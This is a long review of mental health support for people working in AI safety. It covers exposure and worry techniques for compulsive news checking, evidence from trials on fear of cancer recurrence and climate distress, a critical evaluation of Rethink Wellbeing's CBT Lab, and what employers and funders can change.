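Therapists have long treated phobias with exposure, in which people repeatedly face what they fear until they learn that they can bear it. Greenberg explained why reading frightening AI news all day often doesn't have this effect, using the example of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend watches weather reports constantly and cancels if conditions look doubtful. He learns from each safe landing that flying is safe if he has checked the weather and it is perfect, so he has to check again before the next flight.

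A researcher who refreshes X every 20 minutes may be learning a similar rule. When the evening passes without disaster, they learn only that evenings are bearable if they keep checking.

Rodriguez objected that, unlike flying, AI may not be safe. Therapists can't use exposure to teach a client that AI is harmless, and they shouldn't try. But constantly checking the news doesn't make anyone safer. A client who stops checking for an evening can learn that the urge fades even if they don't act on it, and that the news they missed would not have changed what they did that night.

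Boettcher told Rodriguez and colleagues that therapists used to judge exposure by how far distress fell. She now cares more about whether clients become willing to feel uncomfortable and still choose what to do. Small ways of escaping the discomfort, such as apologising repeatedly, can undermine what clients learn from exposure. Rodriguez once spent about five hours on a brainstorm that a colleague probably meant to take 20 minutes. Sending it after 20 minutes with a string of apologies would have been an improvement, but Rodriguez could then have credited any praise to the apologies.

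It also helps to start with something easy. When Greenberg had severe social anxiety, his therapist first sent him to ask strangers in a bar for the time, and only later to start conversations. Starting with the most frightening task can work, but people often panic and leave, which may strengthen the fear. Someone who can't stop checking might therefore begin with half an hour without a phone, rather than by reading the bleakest scenario they can find.

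Fixed limits on news make this easier to keep up. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, because he thinks anything less important can wait. An AI policy analyst needs more than that, but can still choose a few reliable sources and a time to read them. Greenberg compares this to keeping one complete to-do list, which lets people stop trying to remember everything. A tester who may have to respond to an incident at night could ask a colleague to phone, and then put the screen away.

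Boettcher recommends a similar limit for worry. The client schedules "worry time" in the calendar and uses it to solve a problem or plan something useful. If nothing can be done, the client can spend the time grieving or talking to someone. When the worry comes up at other times, the client postpones it until the next worry time. This works better than trying to suppress the thought, because telling yourself not to think about something reminds you of it.

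### Acceptance, guilt and rest

Accepting that a catastrophe is possible, as Greenberg recommends, partly means changing what one expects from the future. He compares two people who each have $7,000 in the bank. One has just lost $3,000 and feels terrible, while the other has just gained $3,000 and is delighted. A researcher who still compares their prospects with the long, safe future they expected at 20 will keep feeling the loss, and may feel steadier once they expect something less certain. The analogy is imperfect because the $3,000 is definitely gone, while the catastrophe may never happen, so treating extinction as settled would be adjusting too far.

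Guilt is harder to give up because it often helps people get work done. Boettcher admits to struggling with the belief that any unused capacity is a moral error. People who act on that belief put any energy they recover into more work, so they never have any in reserve for a bad week. Greenberg uses the term "dirty fuel", borrowed from podcast guest Stephen Zerfas, for harsh self-criticism that produces results but does serious psychological harm.

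He suggests trying a different motive on something unimportant first, since he doesn't expect anyone to switch overnight. A client might write a minor memo with a friend, or start with the part that seems interesting. If the memo is just as good, the client has some evidence that guilt wasn't necessary. The therapist who ran the 2024 workshop asks people to turn a fear into a goal. "I mustn't embarrass myself in this talk" might become "I want two people to understand the result".

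The guilt may also have less to do with saving the world than it seems. Rodriguez noticed that some of the reluctance to rest came from wanting to impress colleagues and a manager. Calculating the marginal value of an hour's work would not remove that motive, but an honest conversation with the manager might help.

Someone who scrolls through X after work may finish more tense than they started, then decide to use the time better by answering emails. Greenberg thinks this is a common mistake, because the person needs rest, and answering emails satisfies a wish to be productive but leaves them just as tired. A better replacement is something equally restful that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend.

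Greenberg also thinks people burn out partly because they neglect the things they value besides impact, and those things then matter more and more to them. Rodriguez wanted a child but also felt a duty to work 80-hour weeks. It helped to treat the wish and the duty as two parts of the same person, hear each out, and grieve for the one that would lose. Rodriguez decided to have the child.

A committed utilitarian could reply that this describes what people want, without settling what they ought to do. Rodriguez put roughly this objection to Greenberg, who doesn't believe in moral duties that hold regardless of a person's values, though he knows many philosophers disagree. His more practical answer is that even someone with such a duty will carry it out badly if they ignore what their mind needs. That justifies a good deal of rest and friendship, though perhaps less than the person wants.

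People in AI safety may be especially tempted to stop at understanding all this, but a researcher can explain the story of the frightened flyer and still take a phone to bed. Boettcher warns that understanding a psychological problem feels like most of the work but is "approximately none" of it.

### Eight weeks with an invented client

Tomas tests AI models at a non-profit and thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. He checks the news about 40 times a day, reads in bed until one in the morning and hasn't seen his old friends for months. In the first session his therapist asks about his mood, sleep and drinking, and whether he has had thoughts of suicide. Tomas is tense and tired but still enjoys things, so they decide to work on the news checking first.

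During the second week he keeps a record of his checks. Of roughly 280, two turn up something he needs for his job. He makes most of the checks when he is bored or stuck on difficult work.

In week three he starts reading the news at 12:30 and 5:00, for 20 minutes each time, and a colleague agrees to phone if anything is urgent. He also leaves his phone in the kitchen from 9:00 to 10:00 every evening. He predicts his distress will stay at 9 out of 10 for the whole hour. On the first night it reaches 8 but falls to 4 by 10:00.

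The fourth week seems to go even better, until he notices that he has been asking his flatmate whether anything has happened, which is another way of checking the weather. The flatmate agrees to stop answering.

In week five he adds two half-hours of worry time. On Tuesday he uses the time to write to his manager about a gap in the tests. On Friday he can't think of anything useful to do, so he cries for a while and then makes dinner.

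They turn to guilt in week six. Tomas gave up Sunday football a year ago because it felt selfish. He predicts his enjoyment will be 2 out of 10, plays anyway and rates it 7. Afterwards he tells a friend that work has been frightening lately. The friend thinks the fears about AI are overblown, but Tomas doesn't try to defend his forecast, and the friend asks how he has been sleeping.

A powerful new model comes out in week seven. Tomas reads about it until three in the morning and misses football. He and the therapist work out what triggered this, and he goes back to his two reading slots the next day.

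By week eight, Tomas checks about eight times a day and is usually asleep by midnight. He still thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, and some evenings he is still afraid. Real therapy is often less tidy. If he had been losing interest in everything by this point, the therapist would have needed to look again for depression rather than set more exercises.

### Trials with people whose fears are realistic

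Nobody seems to have tested any of this in a trial with AI safety workers. Boettcher put the average effect of psychotherapy at about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no treatment, which means the average treated person does better than about 79% of untreated people. The best evidence on fears of a real danger comes from cancer patients, and the effects there are smaller.

Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, combined 23 controlled trials that included 2,965 patients in total. Straight after treatment, fear was 0.33 standard deviations lower in treated patients than in the comparison groups (95% interval 0.20 to 0.46), so the average treated patient was less afraid than about 63% of the comparison patients. After an average of 29 weeks, the difference was 0.28.

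The true effect on very frightened people could be larger or smaller. Only eight trials were mainly about fear of recurrence, and just four of those required patients to be very afraid at the start, so many participants had little fear to reduce. But patients in most comparison groups got no attention from a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having someone to talk to.

Therapies that targeted processes such as worry and rumination had an effect of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for traditional CBT, which focuses more on the content of beliefs. This supports the advice not to debate an AI researcher's forecast. But the two figures come from different trials with different patients, and Tauber and colleagues report the advantage only straight after treatment. The advantage is also hard to reconcile with Boettcher's view that the type of therapy matters less than whether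 clients trust their therapist and expect treatment to help.

A more recent trial, reported in *E-Health Intervention for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Lyhne, Smith and colleagues, 2025), selected people who were clearly afraid that their cancer would return. It analysed 95 Danish survivors of bowel cancer, five to ten years after diagnosis. One group had a ten-week online programme with written support from a psychologist. The programme covered accepting uncertainty, controlling worry and deciding how much to monitor one's health. The others were referred to a website with videos and meditation exercises.

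Three months after the programme, fear had fallen by 21.7 points on a 168-point scale in the treated group and by 2.6 points in the other group, an effect size of 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.10). At six months the effect size was 0.38, with an interval that included zero. The difference between the groups' average improvements barely changed over that time, from 19.1 points to 17.9. The published effect sizes match the gap between the groups' final scores instead, which would explain why they fell more steeply.

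Dropout is a bigger concern. At three months, 22 of the 27 treated people who replied (81%) were below the cut-off for clinical fear, compared with 18 of 42 (43%) in the other group. But 15 treated people and 11 in the other group did not reply. If all of them were still clinically afraid, the shares below the cut-off would be 52% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Climate distress is closer to the situation in AI safety, because the threat is to everyone and no individual can remove it. Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 people to eight weeks of online CBT or a waiting list. The programme explicitly avoided questioning how serious climate change is. It had large effects on depression (0.87), stress (0.76) and distress about the climate (0.79), but no significant effect on anxiety or insomnia. The anxiety and insomnia results matter because difficulty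 switching off was the most common complaint across all the causes in the 2026 survey.

Many people fear that they would do less if they felt better. The treated group didn't report significantly less environmentally friendly behaviour than the waiting-list group, which is encouraging, but with 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate drop.

*Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine participants about the treatment, some held a year or more later. Participants seem to have adjusted in different directions. One said that a "sober concern" had replaced "doomsday panic", and had finally found the energy to become an activist. Another turned down some voluntary work to keep their commitment manageable. Several struggled to keep up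 with the pace, and some wanted to talk to a person rather than exchange text messages. People who disliked the programme may have been less willing to be interviewed, and the interviewer had helped to write it and had been one of its therapists.

Other approaches to climate distress have done less well. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a pilot study of schoolchildren, found no reduction in eco-anxiety compared with a control group, though discussing the subject didn't make the children more anxious.

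The better results may not carry over fully to AI safety. In 18 of the 23 cancer trials, most participants had no sign of disease, and the Danish survivors had already passed the years when recurrence is most likely. Many AI researchers think the danger they fear is growing, and they have no equivalent of a clear scan to reassure them. Cancer survivors also don't usually feel responsible for curing other people. Climate change is a better match on responsibility, but it moves more slowly, and people who limit climate news at home may not have to read about it at work the next day.

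Given the trials, clients can still reasonably expect some relief even if they think the feared event is as likely as before. A client choosing a therapist could ask how the therapist would work with fear of an event that neither of them can rule out. A therapist may be able to answer this without knowing much about AI.

### When self-help is not enough

People can try news limits, worry time and better rest on their own, but unsupported programmes seem to help only some users. In *Feasibility and preliminary efficacy of iConquerFear*, cancer survivors worked through an online course without a therapist. Their average fear fell considerably (an effect size of 0.74 relative to their earlier scores), but only a quarter reported a clinically significant change. The study had no control group, so some participants might have improved without the course.

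*Stepped-care models for cancer symptom management* describes a small study of people who had survived melanoma that had spread. About 27 people with milder fear used self-management and hardly changed (0.1). About 12 with moderate or severe fear had five individual therapy sessions and improved much more (0.7). People weren't assigned to the groups at random, and the therapy group had more room to improve. Even after therapy, that group's average fear score was higher than the self-management group's had been at the start, so five sessions may not be enough for someone who is very afraid.

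Getting help early is easier. The therapist at the 2024 workshop recommends keeping a list of personal warning signs, such as irritability or avoiding friends, and checking it every week or month. Waking up stressed every day, sleeping badly or losing motivation would be good reasons to see a therapist before work becomes impossible.

Some problems need a doctor rather than another technique. Low mood or loss of interest on most days for two weeks or more could be depression, whatever the person believes about AI. The Danish trial excluded people with severe depression and other urgent problems and advised them to seek professional care, so it did not test how well such a programme would work for them.

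Anyone thinking about suicide should tell someone the same day and contact a doctor or crisis line, or the emergency services if they might act on the thoughts. They shouldn't save these thoughts for worry time. A worried friend can ask directly about suicide and stay with the person until help arrives.

Hearing voices, finding secret messages in ordinary events or becoming certain of a terrifying new belief can be signs of psychosis, which also needs urgent medical care. So does sleeping very little for several nights while thoughts race, especially if the person feels full of energy. This can be the start of mania, a state of extreme energy and impaired judgement that lost sleep can make worse.

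Colleagues in AI safety might miss these signs, because believing that one's work could affect the survival of humanity is fairly normal in the field. A sudden change is more informative than the belief itself. If someone who used to discuss the risk calmly now talks too fast to interrupt, hasn't slept for days and believes that only they can save the world, their friends should get medical help that day and leave the argument about AI for later.

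## Rethink Wellbeing and other support run by the community

Most people in AI safety who are under strain don't need urgent medical care, but an hour of therapy or coaching typically costs $100 to $200. Effective altruists have tried to organise cheaper support. Their best-documented attempt is the CBT Lab, an online course run by Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch non-profit founded in February 2023. Participants learn CBT techniques in small peer groups guided by a volunteer.

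### How the CBT Lab works

The course is for "ambitious altruists", by which Rethink Wellbeing means people who work at EA organisations, earn money to give it away, or are trying to start a career of this kind. About a third of past participants were students. Some worked at the Center for AI Safety or the AI Safety Institute, but the published results don't show how many participants worked in AI safety or whether they did better or worse than the others.

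The organisers of the 2024 groups excluded anyone in acute crisis and anyone who rated their own social skills very low, according to the registration of that year's study, Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*. Both rules make sense for groups led by volunteers, though the second probably turns away some of the loneliest applicants.

Groups of about five peers meet online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, practise alone for three weeks and meet once more in week 12. The organisers try to group people of similar age and career stage. Between meetings, participants read a chapter of a workbook, try its techniques and discuss problems in an online community. Rethink Wellbeing estimates that this takes four or five hours a week, which comes to 48 to 60 hours over the course.

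In 2024 people could also choose between two other versions. CBT Mini had three group sessions instead of nine, in groups of up to 30. The other version used internal family systems (IFS), a therapy that treats conflicting motives as parts of a person. For example, someone who can't stop working might ask what the part of them that insists on working is afraid of. Participants in the IFS version read Jay Earley's self-help book *Self-Therapy* instead of the CBT workbook.

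The facilitators are volunteers. More than 120 people applied for the role in 2023, and the organisers had trained six by the end of that year. A clinical psychologist now trains and supervises them. In nearly 1,000 weekly evaluations, participants gave their facilitators an average of 9.3 out of 10. These ratings show that participants liked their facilitators, but they don't show whether a facilitator would notice if someone's depression was getting worse.

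Rethink Wellbeing's course once had a full price of $550, with stipends for people who couldn't afford it. *12 Weeks to Feel Better & Do More Good*, the call for the 2025 cohort, listed prices starting at $0. The winter 2026–27 course is free, and the organisation's operations lead has named the EA Infrastructure Fund as its current funder. Participants pay a deposit of $200, or less than $50 if money is tight, which is refunded if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. The deposit probably improves attendance, but someone who misses two sessions because they are too depressed to get up could lose it.

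In August 2026 the operations lead wrote on the EA Forum that AI safety would be one of the highest priorities for the next cohort, tentatively due to start in early or mid-November. The course was struggling to reach organisations where its staff had no contacts. Applications closed on 5 October. By early December no public source had confirmed that the groups had started.

### How participants' symptoms changed

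*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 218 people who took the standard course between 2023 and 2025. It measured anxiety with the GAD-7 and depression with the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death and self-harm, so someone has to ask about suicidal thoughts separately.

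| Cohort | Depression before | Depression at week 12 | Change in anxiety | Sessions attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.72 | 6.78 | −1.81 | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.90 | 7.31 | −1.17 | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.58 | 6.22 | −2.05 | 90% |

The average participant's depression score started a little below the usual cut-off of 10 and improved by about two points. The change in depression was statistically significant every year, but the change in anxiety was significant only in 2025. On combined scales, mental health burden fell by about half a standard deviation and self-rated productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52.

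Similar results three years running are unlikely to be due to chance, but they would also appear every year if people tend to apply when they feel unusually bad and would have recovered anyway. The published results stop at week 12, although in 2023 the organisers planned another survey three to six months after the course.

In an announcement, Rethink Wellbeing describes its 2024 study as a "controlled clinical trial", which could mislead a casual reader. The comparison groups took other versions of the same course, participants chose their own version, and nobody went untreated. The organisation acknowledges this in the same announcement, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the course caused the improvement.

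The comparison between versions is also weak. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in outcomes between standard CBT (57 people), CBT Mini (43) and IFS (37). Their test statistics imply that only about 95 of the 137 people were in the week-12 comparison, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Attendance did differ, at 81% for standard CBT, 74% for IFS and 51% for CBT Mini.

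The evaluation is not very independent either. At least four of the seven authors have worked or volunteered for Rethink Wellbeing. Hannah Boettcher has advised the organisation, and Spencer Greenberg, who ran the 2026 survey, is one of its listed references. A programme run by Greenberg's ClearerThinking gave the organisation an early grant. The figures may still be right, but an outside team should try to reproduce them.

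### Does the course add eight productive hours a week?

Rethink Wellbeing has claimed gains of 5 to 9 productive hours a week for its 2023 participants and about 8 for those in 2024 and 2025. In August 2026 its operations lead gave a range of 4 to 8 hours. The 2024 calculation is in a footnote to Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024). Participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week than before. They also rated their productivity during working hours about 19% higher, which the organisers converted into another 5.2 hours.

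Two-thirds of the "extra workday" therefore comes from converting how productive participants felt into hours. Someone who works 30 hours both before and after the course, but feels 19% more productive afterwards, counts as having gained 5.7 hours. That feeling may be accurate, but nobody checked it against finished work or a manager's opinion. Participants who have spent around 50 hours on a course also have a motive to believe it helped.

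The extra 2.7 hours of work are more concrete, but they don't always mean the course helped. A student might work more because term has started. For someone who already can't stop thinking about work, spending those extra hours working on a Sunday could be a sign that the course has failed.

Drop-out probably inflates the average as well. Of the 59 people who started the standard course in 2024, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the week-12 survey, so the average covers only 48. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average gain falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4.

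The largest uncertainty is how much of the improvement came from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. People often sign up for help during a bad month. Suppose the average depression score in the EA community is 6, and people who score above it usually move 40% of the way back to it within three months without help. The 2025 participants started at 8.6, so about 1 point of their 2.4-point improvement would then have happened anyway.

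These assumptions are invented, and the natural improvement could be smaller. In the Danish trial with cancer survivors, people who were only referred to a website hardly improved. But those survivors had been living with cancer for years, and their fear may have been steadier than the mood of someone who applies after a bad month. If 40% of the productivity gain would also have happened anyway, the estimate roughly halves:

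| Assumption | Total weekly gain | Extra hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| The 11 missing people gained nothing | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 40% of the remaining gain would have happened anyway | 3.9 | 1.3 |

Even a gain of 3.9 hours a week would make up for the 48 to 60 hours spent on the course after 12 to 15 weeks, if it lasted that long. Rethink Wellbeing values the benefit at $8,900 to $12,100 per person by assuming that a gain of 8 hours a week lasts for a year, but its surveys covered only a few months.

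One reader worried that participants would feel pressure to show that they had become more productive, when such pressure is often what made them unhappy. Sam Bernecker, who managed the programme, had already answered a similar objection by arguing that some people in EA don't feel they deserve to look after themselves, and that the prospect of helping others more can ease their guilt. During the course, facilitators don't emphasise productivity, and participants can work on the belief that they must be productive to have any worth.

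### What controlled trials add

Akin, a programme manager at Rethink Wellbeing, wrote in December 2025 that the CBT Lab's improvements were similar to those in one-to-one psychotherapy. Akin was comparing participants' change over time with results from trials that subtract the change in an untreated group. Before-and-after improvements are often large even when people have very little help. In Etzelmueller (2024), symptoms fell by 0.83 standard deviations (95% interval 0.63 to 1.03) among patients who used an online programme on their own. That is larger than the CBT Lab's improvement of about 0.5, although those patients may have been more unwell and so had more room to improve.

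The controlled trials with cancer survivors and people distressed about the climate suggest that guided online CBT can work, but psychologists or therapists gave the guidance in both. Kuhlmeier and colleagues point out that much less is known about groups led by volunteers with minimal training, so the trials don't show how much such a group would help an AI safety researcher.

The guide may matter less than one would expect. Krämer (2022) tested an online self-help programme for depression and found that a guided version was no better than an unguided one. A group might still stop people from giving up. Only 48% of the participants in Etzelmueller's study completed every module, while people in the standard CBT Lab attended at least 80% of sessions on average. However, attending a session is easier than completing a module, and people can attend every week without getting better.

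Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial with about 150 people for 2024 but then let participants choose their version. It had also missed a good opportunity to randomise in 2023, when more than 350 people applied for 42 or 55 places (its posts differ, and *Applications Open* gives the larger figure). It could have drawn lots for the places and sent the same surveys to all applicants.

A fair trial of the CBT Lab is still feasible. Fassnacht, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a similar online group programme with university students (*A Group-Facilitated, Internet-Based Intervention to Promote Mental Health and Well-Being*). The CBT Lab could randomly assign half its applicants to start at once and the other half to start 12 weeks later, so everyone would eventually get a place. With about 100 people in each half, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect of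 0.4 standard deviations.

### Directories, coaches and peer groups

People who want individual help can use the EA Mental Health Navigator, a website that lists therapists and coaches. It was still running in August 2026, with about 80 providers. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog have a similar list of clinicians. Julian Hazell, whose post about the 2026 survey started the argument over academia, had looked for a therapist using these resources and not found them very helpful.

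A newer project, the Frontier Therapist Network, aims to train therapists as well as list them. Ramaiz (2026), a clinician, announced it on 7 December in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*. Ramaiz plans to give licensed therapists two free online classes in January 2027 and then publish a directory of those who complete them. The network will concentrate on California, New York and London. The classes could save clients from having to explain what alignment is, but they won't make a poor therapist good. Ramaiz is also collecting recommendations from former clients, which may be more useful for finding good therapists.

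Funders have occasionally paid for therapy directly. Longterm Wiki's *Subsidizing psychotherapy for EAs* records an EA Infrastructure Fund grant to Boettcher that subsidised therapy while she moved into treating this community.

The non-profit AI Safety Support used to offer health coaching to people in the field. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) still pointed readers to the organisation in the April 2023 update of their guide, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, but it is unclear whether anyone still provides the coaching. The guide mostly collects essays about living with the risk from AI. Scammell and DivineMango warn that an essay about rising to the challenge may help someone who feels helpless but overwhelm someone who already feels responsible for everything. Readers without a friend or therapist to help them choose have to guess which essays will suit them.

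Peer groups cost even less. Rethink Wellbeing runs a support network on Slack, and at least one organiser has experimented with small mutual-support groups in EA. An engineer from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people responsible for similar problems at different companies worked through technical questions, within the limits of confidentiality. Nobody had to ask for help, and the meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but the engineer felt less alone with the problems. No one seems to have measured whether any of these groups reduces distress.

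### Why so few people contact a coach

In August 2026 a coach who had been involved in EA for a decade reported receiving perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community in almost five years of coaching, apart from contacts made at EA conferences, and taking on fewer than half of them. The coach found this puzzling because the survey had found plenty of distress, the directory listed 80 providers, and a Slack channel for coaches and therapists had 122 members.

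This is one coach's experience. The coach admitted to not promoting the business very hard, and others may be fully booked. If all 80 providers had the same experience, together they would receive about 190 enquiries a year. More than 350 people applied to the CBT Lab in 2023, when it was new and barely advertised. Applying is easier than attending, but people evidently seek some kinds of help. We can test the usual explanations by comparing the course with the coach.

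Lack of awareness is probably part of the answer. The CBT Lab advertises mainly on forums, in Slack groups and through personal contacts, so an engineer at an AI company who doesn't use those channels may never hear of it. But knowing about a service isn't enough. Hazell found the directories and was disappointed, and about half of the nearly 195,000 people who visited one online depression programme's website left without registering.

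Cost looks more important. Twelve weekly sessions at $100 to $200 each would cost $1,200 to $2,400, which is a lot for someone between two short grants. Only 30% of the CBT Lab's 2023 participants were willing and able to pay even part of the price. But cost is a poor explanation in the case of well-paid staff at AI companies, especially if their employer covers therapy.

Poor fit may matter more to them. Ramaiz has heard from researchers who spent their first few sessions explaining their job and came away feeling disconnected. This can't fully explain the coach's quiet years, since the coach knew the community well. But a directory of 80 may contain very few people who suit any one client. Some are coaches, who can't treat depression, and therapists often need a licence for the place where the client lives. A mental health worker in the same discussion thought clinicians with specialist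 knowledge were scarce, which could be true even while coaches have free time.

Demand for peer groups suggests that stigma is not the main obstacle to seeking help. Hundreds of people applied for the groups, and more than 60% of respondents to a 2023 survey by Rethink Wellbeing preferred peer support. People deterred mainly by stigma should prefer a private conversation with a coach to a group of peers from the same small field, one of whom might later review their grant application. However, the organisation's audience probably likes groups more than most people do, and stigma could still keep others away from every kind of help. One reader asked how the course would deal with people too afraid of judgement to speak. The Berkeley cases also show the risks when one community provides both work and support.

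The CBT Lab takes far longer than a dozen coaching sessions, so guilt about time can't easily explain the difference either. Still, Rethink Wellbeing often meets effective altruists who are averse to looking after themselves. They may find it easier to justify spending 50 hours on a course meant to raise their productivity than one hour on feeling better. Others don't realise they need help. makataomu mistook signs of depression for a lack of discipline, and so would have had little reason to look for a therapist at the time, but might have clicked on an advertisement about procrastination.

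The course also spares people a search that is hard to manage when they are already exhausted. An applicant fills in one form, and the organisers choose the group, the facilitator and the time. Someone using a directory has to compare profiles, write to several providers and perhaps explain their problems again if the first provider is full or unsuitable.

Rethink Wellbeing could test whether cost or finding a therapist is the bigger obstacle among people it can't place in a group. It could randomly assign each person to get a link to the directory, the link and a voucher for three sessions, or a voucher and an appointment with a particular therapist. If adding the voucher to the link made little difference but most people kept the appointment, longer directories would be a poor use of money.

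## What employers, fellowships and funders can change

Therapists and peer groups help people cope with their jobs, but employers and funders can change the jobs themselves. An organisation that moves a deadline or renews contracts early can help 20 people at once, including those who would never contact a coach. Under several proposals made in 2026, AI safety organisations would do more of both.

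### The proposals of 2026

In an August post about the 2026 survey, Julian Hazell listed ideas without much confidence in any of them. They included a vetted network of therapists who know the field, more groups like Rethink Wellbeing's, generous mental health benefits and training for managers. Because the survey pointed to chronic strain more than to illness, Hazell suspected that much of the answer lay in changing everyday norms, such as admiring people for being "hardcore".

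Hazell argues that funders already pay a lot to bring new people into AI safety, so they should also pay to keep the existing ones working well. Hazell names Coefficient Giving and the EA Infrastructure Fund as possible sources of money, and suggests that anyone applying for a grant for another project also ask for mental health support for their own staff. Applicants may fear that asking makes their team look fragile or expensive, so it would help if funders included a line for this support in the budget form.

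A LessWrong post written after the Hugging Face incident calls psychological help for AI safety workers important and neglected. Its writer describes some people working under war-like stress, some who have given up, and some who carry on as if nothing unusual were happening. The writer thinks that systematic help would need little money and no rare skills, and that it doesn't exist mainly because of inertia. They had often seen colleagues get more done once someone dealt with these problems, but had not run a study. The field also has few senior people, and it loses years of experience whenever one burns out.

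The writer worries most about what desperate people might do. Since the incident, some people in the field have been saying "we are in the endgame", and the writer expects many more to say it after the next, worse incident. The writer believes desperate measures are needed and sometimes work, but a few could do enough harm to cancel out everything else the field achieves. People without psychological support would be more likely to choose the harmful ones.

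This is a prediction, though a plausible one, since frightened people who haven't slept tend to judge risks badly. Employers should be careful with the motive it gives them, because an employee who wants to speak to a journalist may be thinking clearly, and a company could find it convenient to treat that as a breakdown. One reader of the post accepted that independent support would leave organisations with less control over their researchers, but thought the researchers' health mattered more.

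Another reader pointed out that the right kind of help depends on how much time is left before superhuman AI. A sabbatical in 2028 is of little use to someone who expects it within a year, but someone who expects it in 15 years has a lot to lose by burning out now. An employer with both on one team could start with changes that help within weeks, such as keeping weekends free of work or deciding on next year's contracts earlier.

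*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy*, another proposal from 2026, is about people facing catastrophic risks in detail for the first time. It suggests proactive therapy and several other measures, at a roughly guessed total cost of $300,000. That is $100 each for 3,000 people, which might buy one session. At $150 a session, the same money would pay for 12 sessions each for about 170 people, which could cover a year's new policy staff.

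### What organisations already do

Many fellowships now have a community health manager, a staff member who handles wellbeing, conflict and misconduct. According to the LessWrong post, these managers are not counsellors and usually have too little time to do more than react to problems. The role also has a built-in conflict of interest. A fellow who tells the manager about a depressive episode is telling an employee of the programme that will decide on their extension, and the manager may have to investigate a complaint against the same fellow a month later. Fellowships could reduce this conflict by stating in writing what the manager will keep private and by keeping the manager out of selection decisions.

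Permanent staff get more conventional benefits, such as the annual leave and hybrid working at the UK AI Security Institute. Hazell had the impression, but wasn't sure, that many AI safety organisations offer good mental health benefits. Rethink Wellbeing has offered to run its free groups for employers as a staff benefit.

Nobody seems to have surveyed these benefits across the field, and firm limits on working hours are hard to find. There also seem to be no public figures on how many fellows see a community health manager, how many employees use a therapy budget, or how much leave people take. Organisations could publish most of these figures without identifying anyone, and a job applicant would learn more from the average number of leave days taken than from the number on offer.

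### Change the work or train the worker?

In its guidelines on mental health at work, the WHO (2022) rated the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence for it. A conditional recommendation means roughly that an employer may reasonably try the measure, but it won't suit every workplace.

| Measure | Recommendation | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing working conditions that harm mental health | Conditional | Very low |
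| Training managers to support staff | Strong | Moderate |
| Teaching all staff to manage stress | Conditional | Low |
| CBT-based or similar help for distressed staff | Conditional | Very low |
| Adjustments for staff with mental health conditions | Strong | Very low |
| Screening staff for mental health problems | None | Unclear whether benefits outweigh harms |

Manager training has the strongest support, but its goals are also the easiest to meet. The WHO recommends it for improving managers' knowledge and behaviour and for making workers more likely to seek help, and a course can do both without reducing anyone's exhaustion. The WHO strongly recommends work adjustments despite weak evidence because it bases that recommendation on human rights principles.

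Researchers disagree about whether employers benefit more from changing the work or from training their staff. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches, using 20 controlled studies of more than 1,500 doctors, according to the AMA's *Burnout best addressed at the organizational level, research shows*. Both approaches reduced burnout. The evidence was stronger for changes made by the organisation, although few organisations had tried any.

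*Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) got the opposite result from 33 studies of doctors in training. Coaching, meditation and other individual programmes reduced exhaustion by 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.40), while organisational changes had no significant effect. This doesn't settle which approach works better, because only eight of the studies were organisational, and six of those changed shift lengths or rest days, which may leave a trainee with the same work to fit into fewer hours. Of the 25 individual studies, 16 compared residents only with their own earlier scores or with the previous year's group, so some of the improvement could have happened anyway.

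Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, reviewed only controlled studies of organisational changes, with or without individual training. Exhaustion fell by 0.30 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42), so the average worker in the changed workplaces was less exhausted than about 62% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.44 where organisations reduced the workload and 0.54 where they combined organisational and individual measures, but each figure comes from just two studies. Bes and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as very low, and only three of their 13 samples came from randomised trials.

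Researchers have studied individual programmes far more than organisational ones, partly because it is easier to assign people at random to a meditation course than to a smaller workload. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies, of which 39 concerned individual programmes and seven organisational ones. Of the 41 studies that measured effectiveness, 34 found a significant improvement in at least one important outcome. This is a generous test, because a study that measures five outcomes can pass by improving only one. Only seven of the 40 randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

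The broadest summary, *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* (Aust, Møller and colleagues, 2023), is more encouraging about changing the work. It combined 52 reviews covering 957 studies and found strong evidence that organisational measures can reduce burnout, and that giving workers more say over their hours improves the balance between work and home. The evidence that more say over hours improves health was less consistent. "Strong" here means that good reviews containing many controlled studies mostly agreed, but the effect could still be small.

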